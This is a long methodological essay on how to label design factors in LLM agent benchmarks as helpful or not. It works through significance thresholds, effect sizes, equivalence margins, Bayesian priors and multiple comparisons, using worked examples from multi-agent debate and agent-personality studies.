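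An exaggerated estimate also makes the next experiment too small. Suppose a second team reads that the reviewer adds 6.5 points and plans a replication with 80% power to detect that gain, which requires 112 bugs by the formula for paired comparisons. If the true gain is 4 points, the replication has only 41% power. It will probably miss significance, and the reviewer's label may change from "positive" to "negative" even though its effect is the same.

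These two measures have critics. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls the idea of a Type S error incoherent because its probability is just a renamed false positive rate in a directional test, or a renamed false discovery rate. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens wrote with colleagues, recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. For exaggeration, it recommends correcting estimates for selection or simply stating the smallest effect that could have been significant (4.8 points here). Gelman replied below Lakens's post that the calculations are useful wherever people select results by significance, and that he rarely needs them because he rarely does so. The two sides disagree about which number to report, but both accept that estimates selected for significance are too large.

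### Comparing a positive factor with a negative one

Suppose the builder also tests a planner agent, in a separate experiment of the same size, and success rises by 6 points. The standard error is again 2.45 points, so p = 0.014 and the planner is labeled positive, while the reviewer, with a gain of 4 points and p = 0.10, is labeled negative. Someone reading a catalog of these labels could conclude that planning helps and reviewing doesn't. But the two estimates differ by only 2 points, and the standard error of that difference is √2 × 2.45, or 3.5 points. The p-value for the hypothesis that the planner and the reviewer are equally good is 0.56.

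The best-known description of this mistake comes from Gelman and Hal Stern, who wrote that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant. In an early post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman mentions meeting it twice within a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. Even p-values far apart can come from effects that the data cannot distinguish, so the problem goes beyond the familiar complaint that 0.049 and 0.051 are nearly the same.

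A builder who can add only one agent should run the planner and reviewer systems on the same bugs and test the difference between them directly, rather than rely on separate comparisons of each with the baseline.

### Wins, ties and losses in research on debate

Some researchers use three labels. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared five debate methods with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a single agent is told to think step by step. They tested four models on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, for a total of 36 model-benchmark pairs, and repeated the experiments three times. The debate methods made about six model calls per question.

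For each pair, they used an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For two groups, this is equivalent to an unpaired t-test. They called the result a tie if p was above 0.05, and otherwise a win or a loss for debate.

No debate method won more than 20% of the 36 comparisons. Four methods won roughly 15%, and Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" and a "devil" argue before a judge, won none. ChatEval, whose agents have different roles and vote on an answer, had the lowest rate of losses. In 20 comparisons on general knowledge, it won 3, tied 11 and lost 6. The two-way rule would record these as 3 positives and 17 negatives, making the ties indistinguishable from the losses.

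The ties deserve a closer look. With the model GPT-4o mini on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, ChatEval scored 68.87 ± 0.94 and chain-of-thought 66.40 ± 1.30. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation of three runs. Whether the gain of 2.47 points is significant takes a few steps to find out:

1. The published standard deviations appear to divide by the number of runs, 3, but an estimate of run-to-run variation should divide by 2. This correction raises them to 1.15 and 1.59.
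2. The standard error of the difference is √[(1.15² + 1.59²)/3], or 1.13 points.
3. The gain is 2.47/1.13, or 2.18 standard errors from zero.
4. With three runs per system, the t-distribution has 4 degrees of freedom, and significance at the 5% level requires 2.78 standard errors. The p-value is about 0.10.

Without the correction in step 1, p would be 0.06, so the result is a tie either way. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to +5.6 points. Most builders would welcome a gain of 2.5 points, and six runs of each system would have had a good chance of detecting it if it was real.

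Other apparent gains in the same table also count as ties. Society of Mind, the original debate method, beat chain-of-thought by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH and by 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The calculation above gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10 for these gains. (The text nevertheless describes this method as behind on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o mini.) A tie here means that three runs did not show a significant difference between two systems. Showing that their scores are equal for practical purposes would require an equivalence test of the kind Tomek and colleagues recommend.

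The large differences are still clear. With GPT-4o mini, Multi-Persona scored 21 points below chain-of-thought on MATH, and Exchange-of-Thought scored 13 points below it on the general knowledge test MMLU. AgentVerse clearly won on the programming benchmark HumanEval, by 7.5 points (p ≈ 0.005). The main conclusion is that these multi-agent methods do not reliably beat one agent told to think step by step. It is based on many losses and few wins, so it does not depend on the tied methods being equally accurate. These results apply only to the fixed questions in each benchmark, because the test accounts only for variation between runs.

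Using GPT-4o mini, the debate methods scored higher than a weaker baseline, a single agent told to answer directly, in 34 of 45 comparisons. That fits the success earlier papers reported.

### What later studies of debate found

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all released in 2024 and far behind current models. The win rates they reported may not apply to newer models, but later work has mostly supported the suspicion that debate's gains come from producing several answers.

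In *Debate or Vote* (2025), a single agent using a small Qwen2.5 model averaged 72.1% across the benchmarks, and a majority vote among agents that never communicated averaged 76.9%. This voting accounted for most of debate's gain. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different control, in which agents revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. On a hard selection of MMLU questions, this isolated self-correction matched or beat debate for all three models tested. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many individual wins and losses canceling out.

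*MADIAVE* (2025) is one exception. It tested debate on using text and images to infer product attributes that a listing does not state outright. With ten model calls for each method, debate reached 87.91% and a majority vote 86.69%. Even a real gain of about 1.2 points would be labeled negative in a small experiment.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open-weight models on 100 problems from each of several benchmarks. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever the models had room to improve. Debate had no advantage over a majority vote among nine samples, the same number of answers that three agents produce in a three-round debate. Voting beat debate by 2.3 points on common-sense questions (p = 0.011), and the two were indistinguishable on MMLU and both mathematics tasks.

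Gelman and Stern warn against concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Here, that mistake would mean concluding that debate is worse than voting for common sense but just as good for academic knowledge. On MMLU, debate was 0.3 points behind voting, so its deficits on the two benchmarks differ by 2 points. If both deficits are about equally uncertain, that difference is roughly 1.6 standard errors, too little to show that the type of question matters.

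Zhang and colleagues proposed mixing different models in one debate, which improved every debate method they tried. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in 80 mixed teams with majority votes among the same models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.61 to −0.52. The two findings are compatible, since mixing models could improve both debate and voting. The interval is more useful than the label "negative" because it shows both that debate lost accuracy and that the loss was less than 2 points. With a loss that small, debate's extra token use may matter more than the lost accuracy. In the single-model comparisons, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, mainly because agents reread one another's answers.

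In an earlier version of that single-model comparison, debate scored 1.8 points below voting. Ferreira and colleagues then found that long debates were overflowing the models' context windows (the limit on how much text a model can take in), and fixing this removed the deficit. A significance test cannot catch such a fault, because the loss was systematic and more runs would only have made it look more certain.

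An easy benchmark can determine the two-way label before anyone tests a factor. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) used just under 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a one-round majority vote and a debate both scored 99.0%, which means the vote got only 2 questions wrong. Even a perfect system would have just 2 gains and no regressions against the vote, and McNemar's test would give p = 0.5, so no design could be labeled positive there. The paper acknowledges this limit and reports that none of its pairwise differences is significant on either benchmark.

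### The dispute over thresholds

Statisticians have argued about cut-offs for decades, and their arguments also apply to labels for design factors. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement says that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a business decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar report that the experts behind it easily found points of both agreement and "intense disagreement". The statement did not recommend that researchers give up the term "statistically significant".

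In March 2019, Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm took that further step in an editorial, advising "don't say it and don't use it". The same week, *Nature* published *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (2019), a comment by Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane. More than 800 researchers signed it, according to Retraction Watch's *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019).

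The critics would keep the p-value and drop the label, so the builder would report p = 0.10 with the estimate and its interval. One reason is that readers take non-significance as proof that there is no effect. The *Nature* comment cites surveys of hundreds of articles that found this misreading in about half of them. Another reason is that if only significant findings attract attention, the published effects are the inflated ones, and attempts to repeat them fail. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017) had already connected significance thresholds with unreplicable research in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*.

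The editorial rejects sorting results by p-value thresholds into any number of classes, so it would also rule out the win, tie and loss labels that Zhang and colleagues use. That seems too strict, because they made 180 comparisons and readers need some way to see a pattern in them. The three labels do little harm when the scores and standard deviations are also reported, as they are here, because anyone can then recalculate a doubtful tie.

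Several prominent researchers objected to retiring statistical significance. John Ioannidis argued in 2019 that bias would go unchecked without rules set in advance. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo had already warned, in the title of her commentary on the 2016 statement, against throwing out "the error control baby" with the bathwater. She worries that a claim is never really tested if no result counts in advance as a failure. Lakens also wants to keep control of the false positive rate, but would often test against the smallest effect that matters.

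The president of the American Statistical Association (ASA) then convened a task force, partly to make clear that the 2019 editorial was not official policy. The resulting *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) calls p-values and significance tests "important tools that should not be abandoned". It says thresholds are helpful "when actions are required" but should depend on the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision, so it is not a general defense of 0.05.

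The two camps disagree less than it may seem from their slogans. Gelman, a persistent critic of significance testing, accepts that a bright-line rule needs a threshold somewhere, and compares that threshold to the voting age. The task force treats statistical significance as separate from practical importance.

### Does a fixed rule serve builders well?

The best argument for the two-way label is that builders have to make decisions, and a rule fixed in advance limits how often they mistake noise for a real effect. This argument can be tested on the 100 factors.

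A significance threshold is much better than keeping every factor that raises the score at all, as many builders do now. Their approach would keep 19 of the 20 helpful factors but also 40 of the 80 useless ones. The threshold keeps 7 helpful factors and 2 useless ones.

Whether 0.05 is the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the slowdown and extra maintenance from keeping any factor are as bad for the builder as losing 2 points. A helpful factor then has a net value of 4 − 2 = 2 points, and a useless one has a net value of −2 points. The best cut-off is the estimate that is equally likely to come from a helpful factor or a useless one. The table gives the total net value of the factors kept, in points, for experiments of the reviewer's size.

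| Helpful factors among the 100 | Best cut-off for p, gains only | Value at that cut-off | Value at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 58.6 | 34.7 |

If only 20 factors help, the conventional rule performs nearly as well as the best one. If 50 help, it loses 40% of the available value, and the best rule keeps any factor with an estimated gain above 2 points, even though such a gain can have a p-value of 0.41. The calculation is crude, since real factors have more than two effect sizes and their gains are rarely additive, but it supports the task force's advice that thresholds should depend on the consequences of error. A team whose components are cheap and easy to remove can reasonably act on evidence that would not justify a published claim.

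The argument about wishful reading is also sound, but a cut-off alone does not prevent wishful reading. A hopeful builder could pick whichever calculation gave a significant result, or add runs until the result was significant, and still follow a rule of "p below 0.05". To prevent this, the rule also has to fix the test, the population of tasks and the number of runs.

Controlling false positives doesn't require a negative label, because it depends only on the condition for calling a factor positive. If the builder wrote "not shown to help" beside the other 91 factors, the factors labeled positive would still include 7 helpful ones and 2 useless ones.

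## Can effect sizes and intervals support better labels?

The label "not shown to help" is accurate, but it covers both a reviewer that might add 8 points and one that could add 1 at most. To tell them apart, a builder needs an effect size, which measures how much the factor changes the outcome, and an interval that shows how precise that measurement is.

### Several measures of the same gain

The reviewer's gain looks different depending on the measure:

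| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 64% − 60% | 4 points |
| Γ, the ratio of success rates | 64 / 60 | 1.07 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 36 / 40 | 0.90 |
| Odds ratio | (64/36) / (60/40) | 1.19 |
| Cohen's d | 4 points / a standard deviation | 0.08 to 1.3 |
| Cliff's δ | chance of a better result − chance of a worse one | 0.04 to 0.64 |

The difference in points is the easiest to act on. Over 1,000 similar bugs, a gain of 4 points means about 40 more repairs.

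A ratio of rates depends on whether the builder counts successes or failures. If a factor raises success from 96% to 98%, Γ is only 1.02, although the system fails half as often. The odds ratio is 2.04, and swapping successes and failures only inverts it. But few people think in odds, and the odds ratio moves closer to 1 when a builder pools tasks of mixed difficulty. For the reviewer's 4-point difference, it is 1.19 on the pooled totals but about 1.5 on each bug in the mixed-effects model.

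Cliff's δ uses only the order of the results. It is the chance that a randomly chosen result with the reviewer is higher than a randomly chosen baseline result, minus the chance that it is lower. For single pass-or-fail episodes, δ is 0.64 × 0.40 − 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.04, the same as the difference in success rates. For whole runs, the reviewer's score is higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairings and lower in 4, so δ is 16/25, or 0.64. Rank-based measures suit graded scores with a few extreme values, or ratings where the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

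### What does Cohen's d divide by?

Cohen's d is a difference divided by a standard deviation. Psychologists use it to compare results from different scales, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A benchmark offers at least three standard deviations to divide by:

| Standard deviation of | Size | d for a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores of single runs | 3.2 points | 1.3 |
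| Paired differences between task averages | 24.5 points | 0.16 |
| Single episodes | 49 points | 0.08 |

The same reviewer's effect can therefore be labeled very large or negligible. The first two values also depend on the size of the experiment. With 400 bugs instead of 100, total scores would vary half as much between runs, so the d of 1.3 would double. With unlimited runs of each bug, the value of 0.16 would rise to 0.28.

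*LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It compares twelve ways of organizing language models that design software. Each variant was run five times on each of eight tasks, ranging from a URL shortener to a collaborative editor. That makes 480 designs, although the paper reports 520. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded them from 1 to 5 on 12 dimensions. The main score is an average that gives each Claude model twice the weight of GPT-OSS.

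In one variant Gemini reviewed its own designs, and in another GPT-OSS reviewed them. Review by a different model raised the average score by 0.113, from 4.493 to 4.606 (d = 0.96, p = 0.0001). By convention this d is a large effect, but the gain is about 3% of the rubric's range, equivalent to raising one of the 12 dimensions by 1.4 points and leaving the others unchanged.

Kanamarlapudi and K do not state what they divided the gain of 0.113 by to get a d of 0.96. The divisor is about 0.12, so they probably used the spread of scores among individual designs, which had a standard deviation of 0.08 for the most consistent variant and 0.23 to 0.27 for the least consistent. If so, the d means that the gain is large compared with the variation between designs from the same workflow, but a builder cannot tell from it whether the designs are noticeably better.

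The p-value comes from a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the rank totals for gains and losses. With one pair for each of the eight tasks, the smallest possible p-value would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. Kanamarlapudi and K must therefore have paired individual runs, probably 40 of them, and treated five designs for the same task as independent. Their result is good evidence about these eight tasks and weaker evidence about software design in general.

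The paper also reports that the graders disagreed about how much the second model helped, with d at 0.65 according to GPT-OSS, 1.11 according to Sonnet and 1.44 according to Opus. But the gains they measured in rubric points were close, at 0.103, 0.109 and 0.120 respectively, so most of the disagreement comes from the standard deviation that d divides by. The agreement on gains is reassuring because GPT-OSS was grading designs it had helped to improve. The values 1.11 and 1.44 also appear later in the paper for a different comparison, so one of the two pairs may be a mistake.

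The divisor affects d even more in a study of agents' personalities. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave some teams of agents instructions such as to be "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". They measured what share of the agents' communication consisted of questions, disagreements and suggestions, as opposed to acknowledgments. The share rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with both GPT-4o and Grok-3, yet d was 12.4 for GPT-4o and 6.9 for Grok-3, because GPT-4o's teams varied less from run to run. Cliff's δ had its maximum size of 1 for both models, since every unkind team had a higher share than every ordinary one. δ describes these results more fairly, but it doesn't measure how far apart two groups are once they no longer overlap.

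### An interval for Γ

Γ divides one uncertain score by another. Its interval is easiest to calculate with logarithms, which turn the ratio into a difference: log Γ = log Φ_M − log Φ_S. The variance is then approximately:

Variance of log Γ ≈ V_M/Φ_M² + V_S/Φ_S² − 2C/(Φ_M × Φ_S)

V_M and V_S are the variances of the two scores. C is their covariance, which is high if both systems find the same bugs hard. For the reviewer:

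1. The scores have standard errors of 3.9 and 4.0 points, so V_M is 0.00150 and V_S is 0.00160.
2. The paired difference has a standard error of 2.45 points, or a variance of 0.00060. This variance equals V_M + V_S − 2C, so C is 0.00125.
3. With Φ_M = 0.64 and Φ_S = 0.60, the variance of log Γ is 0.0016, and its standard error is 0.040.
4. The logarithm of 64/60 is 0.065. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives −0.014 to 0.143.
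5. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95% interval for Γ of 0.99 to 1.15.

The interval includes 1, just as the interval in points includes 0. Leaving out C, as if the systems had attempted different bugs, would widen the ratio interval to 0.89 to 1.27.

The task bootstrap gives nearly the same interval without the formula. In each resample, the builder divides one system's total by the other's. Averaging the ratios for individual bugs would not work, because the ratio is undefined for a bug that the baseline never solves. *PsyAgent* (2026), which tests agents that play human characters, uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples of its 200 characters, so its intervals describe the gain for comparable characters, not just these 200.

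Ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to zero. In the scheduling experiment of Chu and colleagues, success rose from 1% with free conversation to 42% with a protocol and memory, a ratio of 42. If the baseline had been 2%, the ratio would have been 21, while the difference would have changed only from 41 to 40 points. With a baseline of zero, the ratio is undefined. When Keluskar and colleagues had pairs of agents haggle over prices, Grok-3 never reached an agreement under any personality, so the ratio between any two personalities is 0/0. The difference in points is therefore more reliable on very hard tasks.

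### When is an effect too small to matter?

An experiment cannot show that a factor has exactly zero effect, but it can show that the effect is smaller than the smallest effect of interest. An equivalence test does this by reversing the usual null hypothesis. It assumes that the effect is large enough to matter and checks whether the data rule that out. According to Lakens, the method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

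The standard version consists of two one-sided tests. For an estimate e with standard error s, and a margin Δ fixed in advance:

1. Calculate (e + Δ)/s. If it is at least 1.645, the data rule out a loss of Δ or more.
2. Calculate (e − Δ)/s. If it is at most −1.645, the data rule out a gain of Δ or more.
3. If both tests succeed, the factor is equivalent to the baseline within the margin, at the 5% level.

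A simpler, equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval, e ± 1.645s, lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The confidence level is 90% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate. Both tests must succeed, so running two does not raise the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence.

Earlier, the builder's smallest effect of interest was 2 points. Suppose a slower reviewer has to add 3 points to be worth including. The original experiment with 100 bugs could never show equivalence within that margin, because its 90% interval extends 4 points to either side of the estimate. With 295 bugs the standard error falls to 1.43 points and the interval extends 2.35 points, so equivalence is possible, but only if the estimate is within 0.65 points of zero. If the reviewer truly had no effect, that would happen 35% of the time. For a power of 80%, the number of tasks is:

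N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (σ_δ² + 2μ_w/R) / Δ²

This comes to about 570 bugs, slightly more than the 520 needed to detect a gain of 3 points. The formula assumes that the true effect is zero. If a reviewer adds a single point, the experiment would have to be larger to pass the test.

Lakens's textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, recommends setting the margin in the original units instead of in Cohen's d, because a margin in d depends on the observed standard deviation. For a benchmark, the choice of standard deviation matters even more. A margin of d = 0.2 would be 0.6 points with the standard deviation of runs, 4.9 points with that of paired task differences, and 9.8 points with that of single episodes.

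### Four labels from one interval

With a margin and an interval, a builder can replace the two-way label with four:

- Helps: the 95% interval lies entirely above zero.
- Harms: the 95% interval lies entirely below zero.
- Equivalent: the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin.
- Undetermined: none of these is true.

A real gain that is too small to matter can qualify as both "helps" and "equivalent". "Equivalent" is then the more useful label.

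Here are three possible results with a margin of 3 points:

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.45 | −0.8 to 8.8 | 0.0 to 8.0 | Undetermined |
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Helps |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | −2.3 to 3.3 | −1.9 to 2.9 | Equivalent |

The first and last results would both be "negative" under the two-way rule, but the first is a reason to collect more data, while the last is a good reason to drop the reviewer and stop testing it.

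The middle result shows that the reviewer helps, but not that it helps by at least 3 points, since the interval starts at 1.2. A gain can be significant and fail the equivalence test without exceeding the margin. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* that neither test checks whether the effect is larger than the margin.

Under their own procedure, a factor is superior only if the 95% interval lies entirely above +Δ, and inferior only if it lies entirely below −Δ. In their example, a company tests a sales tactic and sets Δ at $10,000 a month because it considers smaller changes unimportant. The company will require the tactic if it proves superior, ban it if inferior, leave the choice to each branch if equivalent, and otherwise continue the experiment. Each label leads to a different action, which is a good test of whether a set of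 labels is useful.

Under this stricter rule, the middle result would be inconclusive. A benchmark would need about 4,700 bugs to have 80% power to show that a true gain of 4 points exceeds 3, which is impractical for most agent benchmarks. Labeling the result "helps" and reporting the interval beside it is a reasonable compromise for builders who can judge for themselves whether a gain of 1.2 points would be enough. Anyone who recommends components to others should probably use the stricter rule.

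The objection to sorting results into classes applies to four labels too, so a label should always appear with its interval. But readers also turn intervals into categories. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo describes a "cliff effect", in which people treat values just inside an error bar as possible and values just outside it as impossible. Arawjo suggests bars that fade out, with the 99% and 99.9% intervals in lighter shades.

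AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error, which would cover the true value only about 68% of the time. Even correct 95% bars on two separate scores are a poor guide to a paired comparison. The baseline's bar would run from 52% to 68% and the reviewer's from 56% to 72%, and this overlap makes the comparison seem unable to detect a difference. A chart of the difference itself, with a bar from −0.8 to 8.8 points, is much more informative.

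### Do agents' personalities make no difference?

The fourth label is most useful for claims of "no effect". Keluskar and colleagues conclude that unkind agents write code about as well as ordinary ones. Teams of three agents worked on five game-programming tasks, and a language model judged how many milestones they reached. The paper describes the effect on milestones as null for three of the four models.

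It gives 95% intervals for d. Dividing each change in milestones by its d recovers the standard deviation, which converts the intervals back into milestones, at least roughly:

| Model | Ordinary team | Unkind team | Interval for the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | −4 to +5 | Undetermined |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | −4 to +1 | Undetermined |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | −6 to +2 | Undetermined |
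| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | −6 to −2 | Harms |

The interval for DeepSeek includes a loss of more than half its milestones, so "null" is far too strong a label. A builder could call all three undetermined results equivalent only with a margin of at least about 5 milestones, close to half of what an ordinary team achieves.

Keluskar and colleagues also found no significant fall in code quality. GPT-4o's score could not have fallen, because its ordinary teams already scored 1.00 in every run, the lowest score on a scale of 1 to 5.

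The evidence of harm is clear in open-ended research tasks. GPT-4o's milestones fell from 10.5 to 3.5 when the prompt asked for unkind and selfish agents, over 30 runs in each condition. But when the prompt instead asked for agents who were "direct, candid, independent-minded", the figure recovered to 8.9. Much of the harm therefore came from the insulting adjectives, so the label "disagreeable agents harm research" would be misleading.

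The data do not rule out a useful gain from personality either. When Claude's coding agents were especially agreeable, their milestones rose from 12.1 to 17.5 (45%). Keluskar and colleagues count this as non-significant and give no interval for it. They also reported that agreeable Claude agents reached a deal in 60% of 100 negotiations, compared with 31% for ordinary ones, a gain of 29 points with a standard error of about 7. (Another table puts the ordinary rate at 40%, which would still leave a gain of 20 points.) Yet they write that agreeableness had no significant effect on any outcome except GPT-4o's bargaining. This personality helps if the builder wants the agents to reach agreement.

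### The probability that a factor is worth having

Builders would often rather know how likely it is that the reviewer adds at least 3 points. A confidence interval cannot give this probability, but a Bayesian analysis can if the builder first chooses a prior.

A flat prior treats every effect as equally plausible in advance. A skeptical prior might instead follow a normal curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of τ = 3 points, which would fit the small gains that most comparisons at equal budgets have found. The updated distribution then has:

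Mean = e × τ²/(τ² + s²), standard deviation = √[τ²s²/(τ² + s²)]

For the original experiment, the skeptical prior pulls the estimate from 4 points down to 4 × 9/15, or 2.4. The table shows how the choice of prior affects the three results:

| Result | Above 3 points, flat prior | Above 3 points, skeptical prior | Within ±3 points, flat prior | Within ±3 points, skeptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
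| 4, standard error 2.45 | 66% | 38% | 34% | 62% |
| 4, standard error 1.43 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 42% |
| 0.5, standard error 1.43 | 4% | 2% | 95% | 97% |

In the original experiment, whether the reviewer is more likely than not to be worth including depends on the prior. With more data, the two priors give closer answers, but the answers still differ by 18 percentage points in the second row.

The Bayesian counterpart of the equivalence test uses the same range, from −Δ to +Δ, and calls it the region of practical equivalence. The builder calculates an interval of the most plausible effects and checks whether this interval lies inside the region. Lakens's chapter explains that with a flat prior and a 90% interval, this check gives the same result as the two one-sided tests.

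The choice of prior can also change the label. For the third result, the 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3 points with the flat prior and from −2.1 to 2.9 with the skeptical one, so only the skeptical prior would lead to a label of equivalence. The chapter adds that no principle fixes the interval's width, and cites one textbook that recommends 67%, 89% and 97% because the numbers are prime and easy to remember. The chapter advises builders who use informative priors to check how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

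The Bayesian approach is most attractive when data are scarce and earlier results are relevant, as is usual with agents. Its drawback for public labels is that a builder who hopes the reviewer works can choose a prior that favors it. Publishing the estimate and standard error lets readers apply their own priors.

### Where does the margin come from?

The margin is best based on the factor's cost. If a factor adds a cost k to every task and each success is worth v, it breaks even when it raises the success rate by k/v. Suppose the reviewer's tokens added $0.30 per bug to the baseline's cost, and a repaired bug was worth $10. To break even, the reviewer would have to raise the repair rate by 3 percentage points. In the running example the token budgets are equal, so the margin only has to cover slower work and extra maintenance.

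When a factor saves money, as some do, the builder only needs to rule out a serious loss of quality. In the study by Kanamarlapudi and K, review by a second model cost $0.27 per design, compared with $0.42 when Gemini reviewed its own work. A builder could switch to the second model even if quality stayed the same. A non-inferiority test is appropriate here because it requires only that the lower end of the interval be above −Δ.

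The comparison is harder with a single unreviewed design, which cost $0.08 and scored 4.514. The second model's review adds 0.092 points for an extra $0.19, but whether that is worth the money depends on the value of a rubric point, which nobody has established. This calculation is much easier with a pass-or-fail benchmark.

If no price is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the experimenter has the resources to study reliably. For the reviewer experiment with 100 bugs, that would be about 7 points. This margin openly reflects the limits of the experiment, but most builders would care about a gain of 5 points, which is below this margin. Lakens accepts that an effect below such a margin could still matter to some people.

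For replicating someone else's experiment, the chapter describes Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach, which sets the margin at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For the reviewer, that margin is about 3.7 points. If a larger experiment ruled out a gain of that size, any remaining effect would be too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably.

These methods lead to different margins, which supports the objection that margins are arbitrary. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that too small a margin leaves the test with little power, while too large a margin makes the claim meaningless. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) questions whether equivalence should be tested at all, because the 5% error rate holds only for the chosen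 margin, which may be hard to defend.

However, the two-way rule has the same problem. In the reviewer experiment, it requires an observed gain of at least 4.8 points, a cut-off that depends on the number of bugs and runs, not on how much a repair is worth. An explicit margin is at least stated openly, so readers can criticize it.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results is a more serious problem. The third result is "equivalent" with a margin of 3 points and "undetermined" with a margin of 2, so a builder who already wanted to drop the reviewer could choose 3 to justify it. The builder should record the margin and the reason for it before the first run, and state the margin wherever the label appears.

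A report can also give the smallest margin for which the factor would count as equivalent. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 2.9 points for the third result and 8.0 for the original experiment. In at least 95% of repetitions, the true effect is no larger than this bound in either direction, and no one has to agree on a margin to calculate it. A reader for whom 2 points matter can see that the third experiment was too small to settle whether the effect is that large.

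## What changes when many factors are tested together?

A builder can label one factor well with an interval and a margin, but most builders test many. The more factors they test, the more likely it is that chance alone will produce an impressive result.

Suppose the builder tests 20 factors at the 5% level and none of them has an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some of those results would be losses, so the chance of at least one false "positive" label is 40%. The expected number of false results is the number of tests times the significance level, which is one for 20 tests and three for 60 tests, the example in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026).

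Choosing the best of many versions causes the same problem, even without a significance test. Suppose the builder writes 12 versions of the reviewer's instructions, and none of them changes the success rate. Each estimated gain has a standard error of 2.45 points, as in the running example. The largest of 12 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.63, so the best version will seem to add 1.63 × 2.45, or 4.0 points, on average, which is the same as the reviewer's estimated gain. The best of 20 ineffective versions would seem to add 4.6 points, and the best of 100 would seem to add 6.1.

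*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. In the simulation, a company that privately tested 20 variants and published only the best raised its score by about 50 points. The variants also differed in true skill, so luck accounts for only part of the gain.

### What a shared baseline changes

The 64% and the 4.0 points are for the case where each factor has its own baseline runs. Builders usually run the baseline once and compare everything with it. If those runs score low by chance, every factor looks better by the same amount.

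How much a shared baseline matters depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows that even if the scores of different systems are unrelated, their leads over a shared baseline have a correlation of 1/2. In the running example, if the factors' effects on individual bugs are unrelated, the correlation is 1/3 because noise in the baseline runs accounts for a third of each difference's variance.

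| | Separate baselines | Shared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one significant result among 20 useless factors | 64% | 52% |
| Average apparent gain of the best of 12 useless versions | 4.0 points | 3.3 points |

When factors share a baseline, their false results tend to occur together, though the expected number is still one in 20. If the five baseline runs happened to average 2.8 points too low, about three of the 20 useless factors would be significant, and nearly all of those would look like gains. A builder who sees several factors seem to work at once should rerun the baseline before trusting the results.

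Running the baseline more often than the other systems also helps, because every comparison uses it. For a fixed total number of runs, run-to-run noise is lowest when the baseline gets √k times as many runs as each of the k factors. For 12 factors with five runs each, that means about 17 baseline runs, which would reduce each standard error from 2.45 to 2.14 points.

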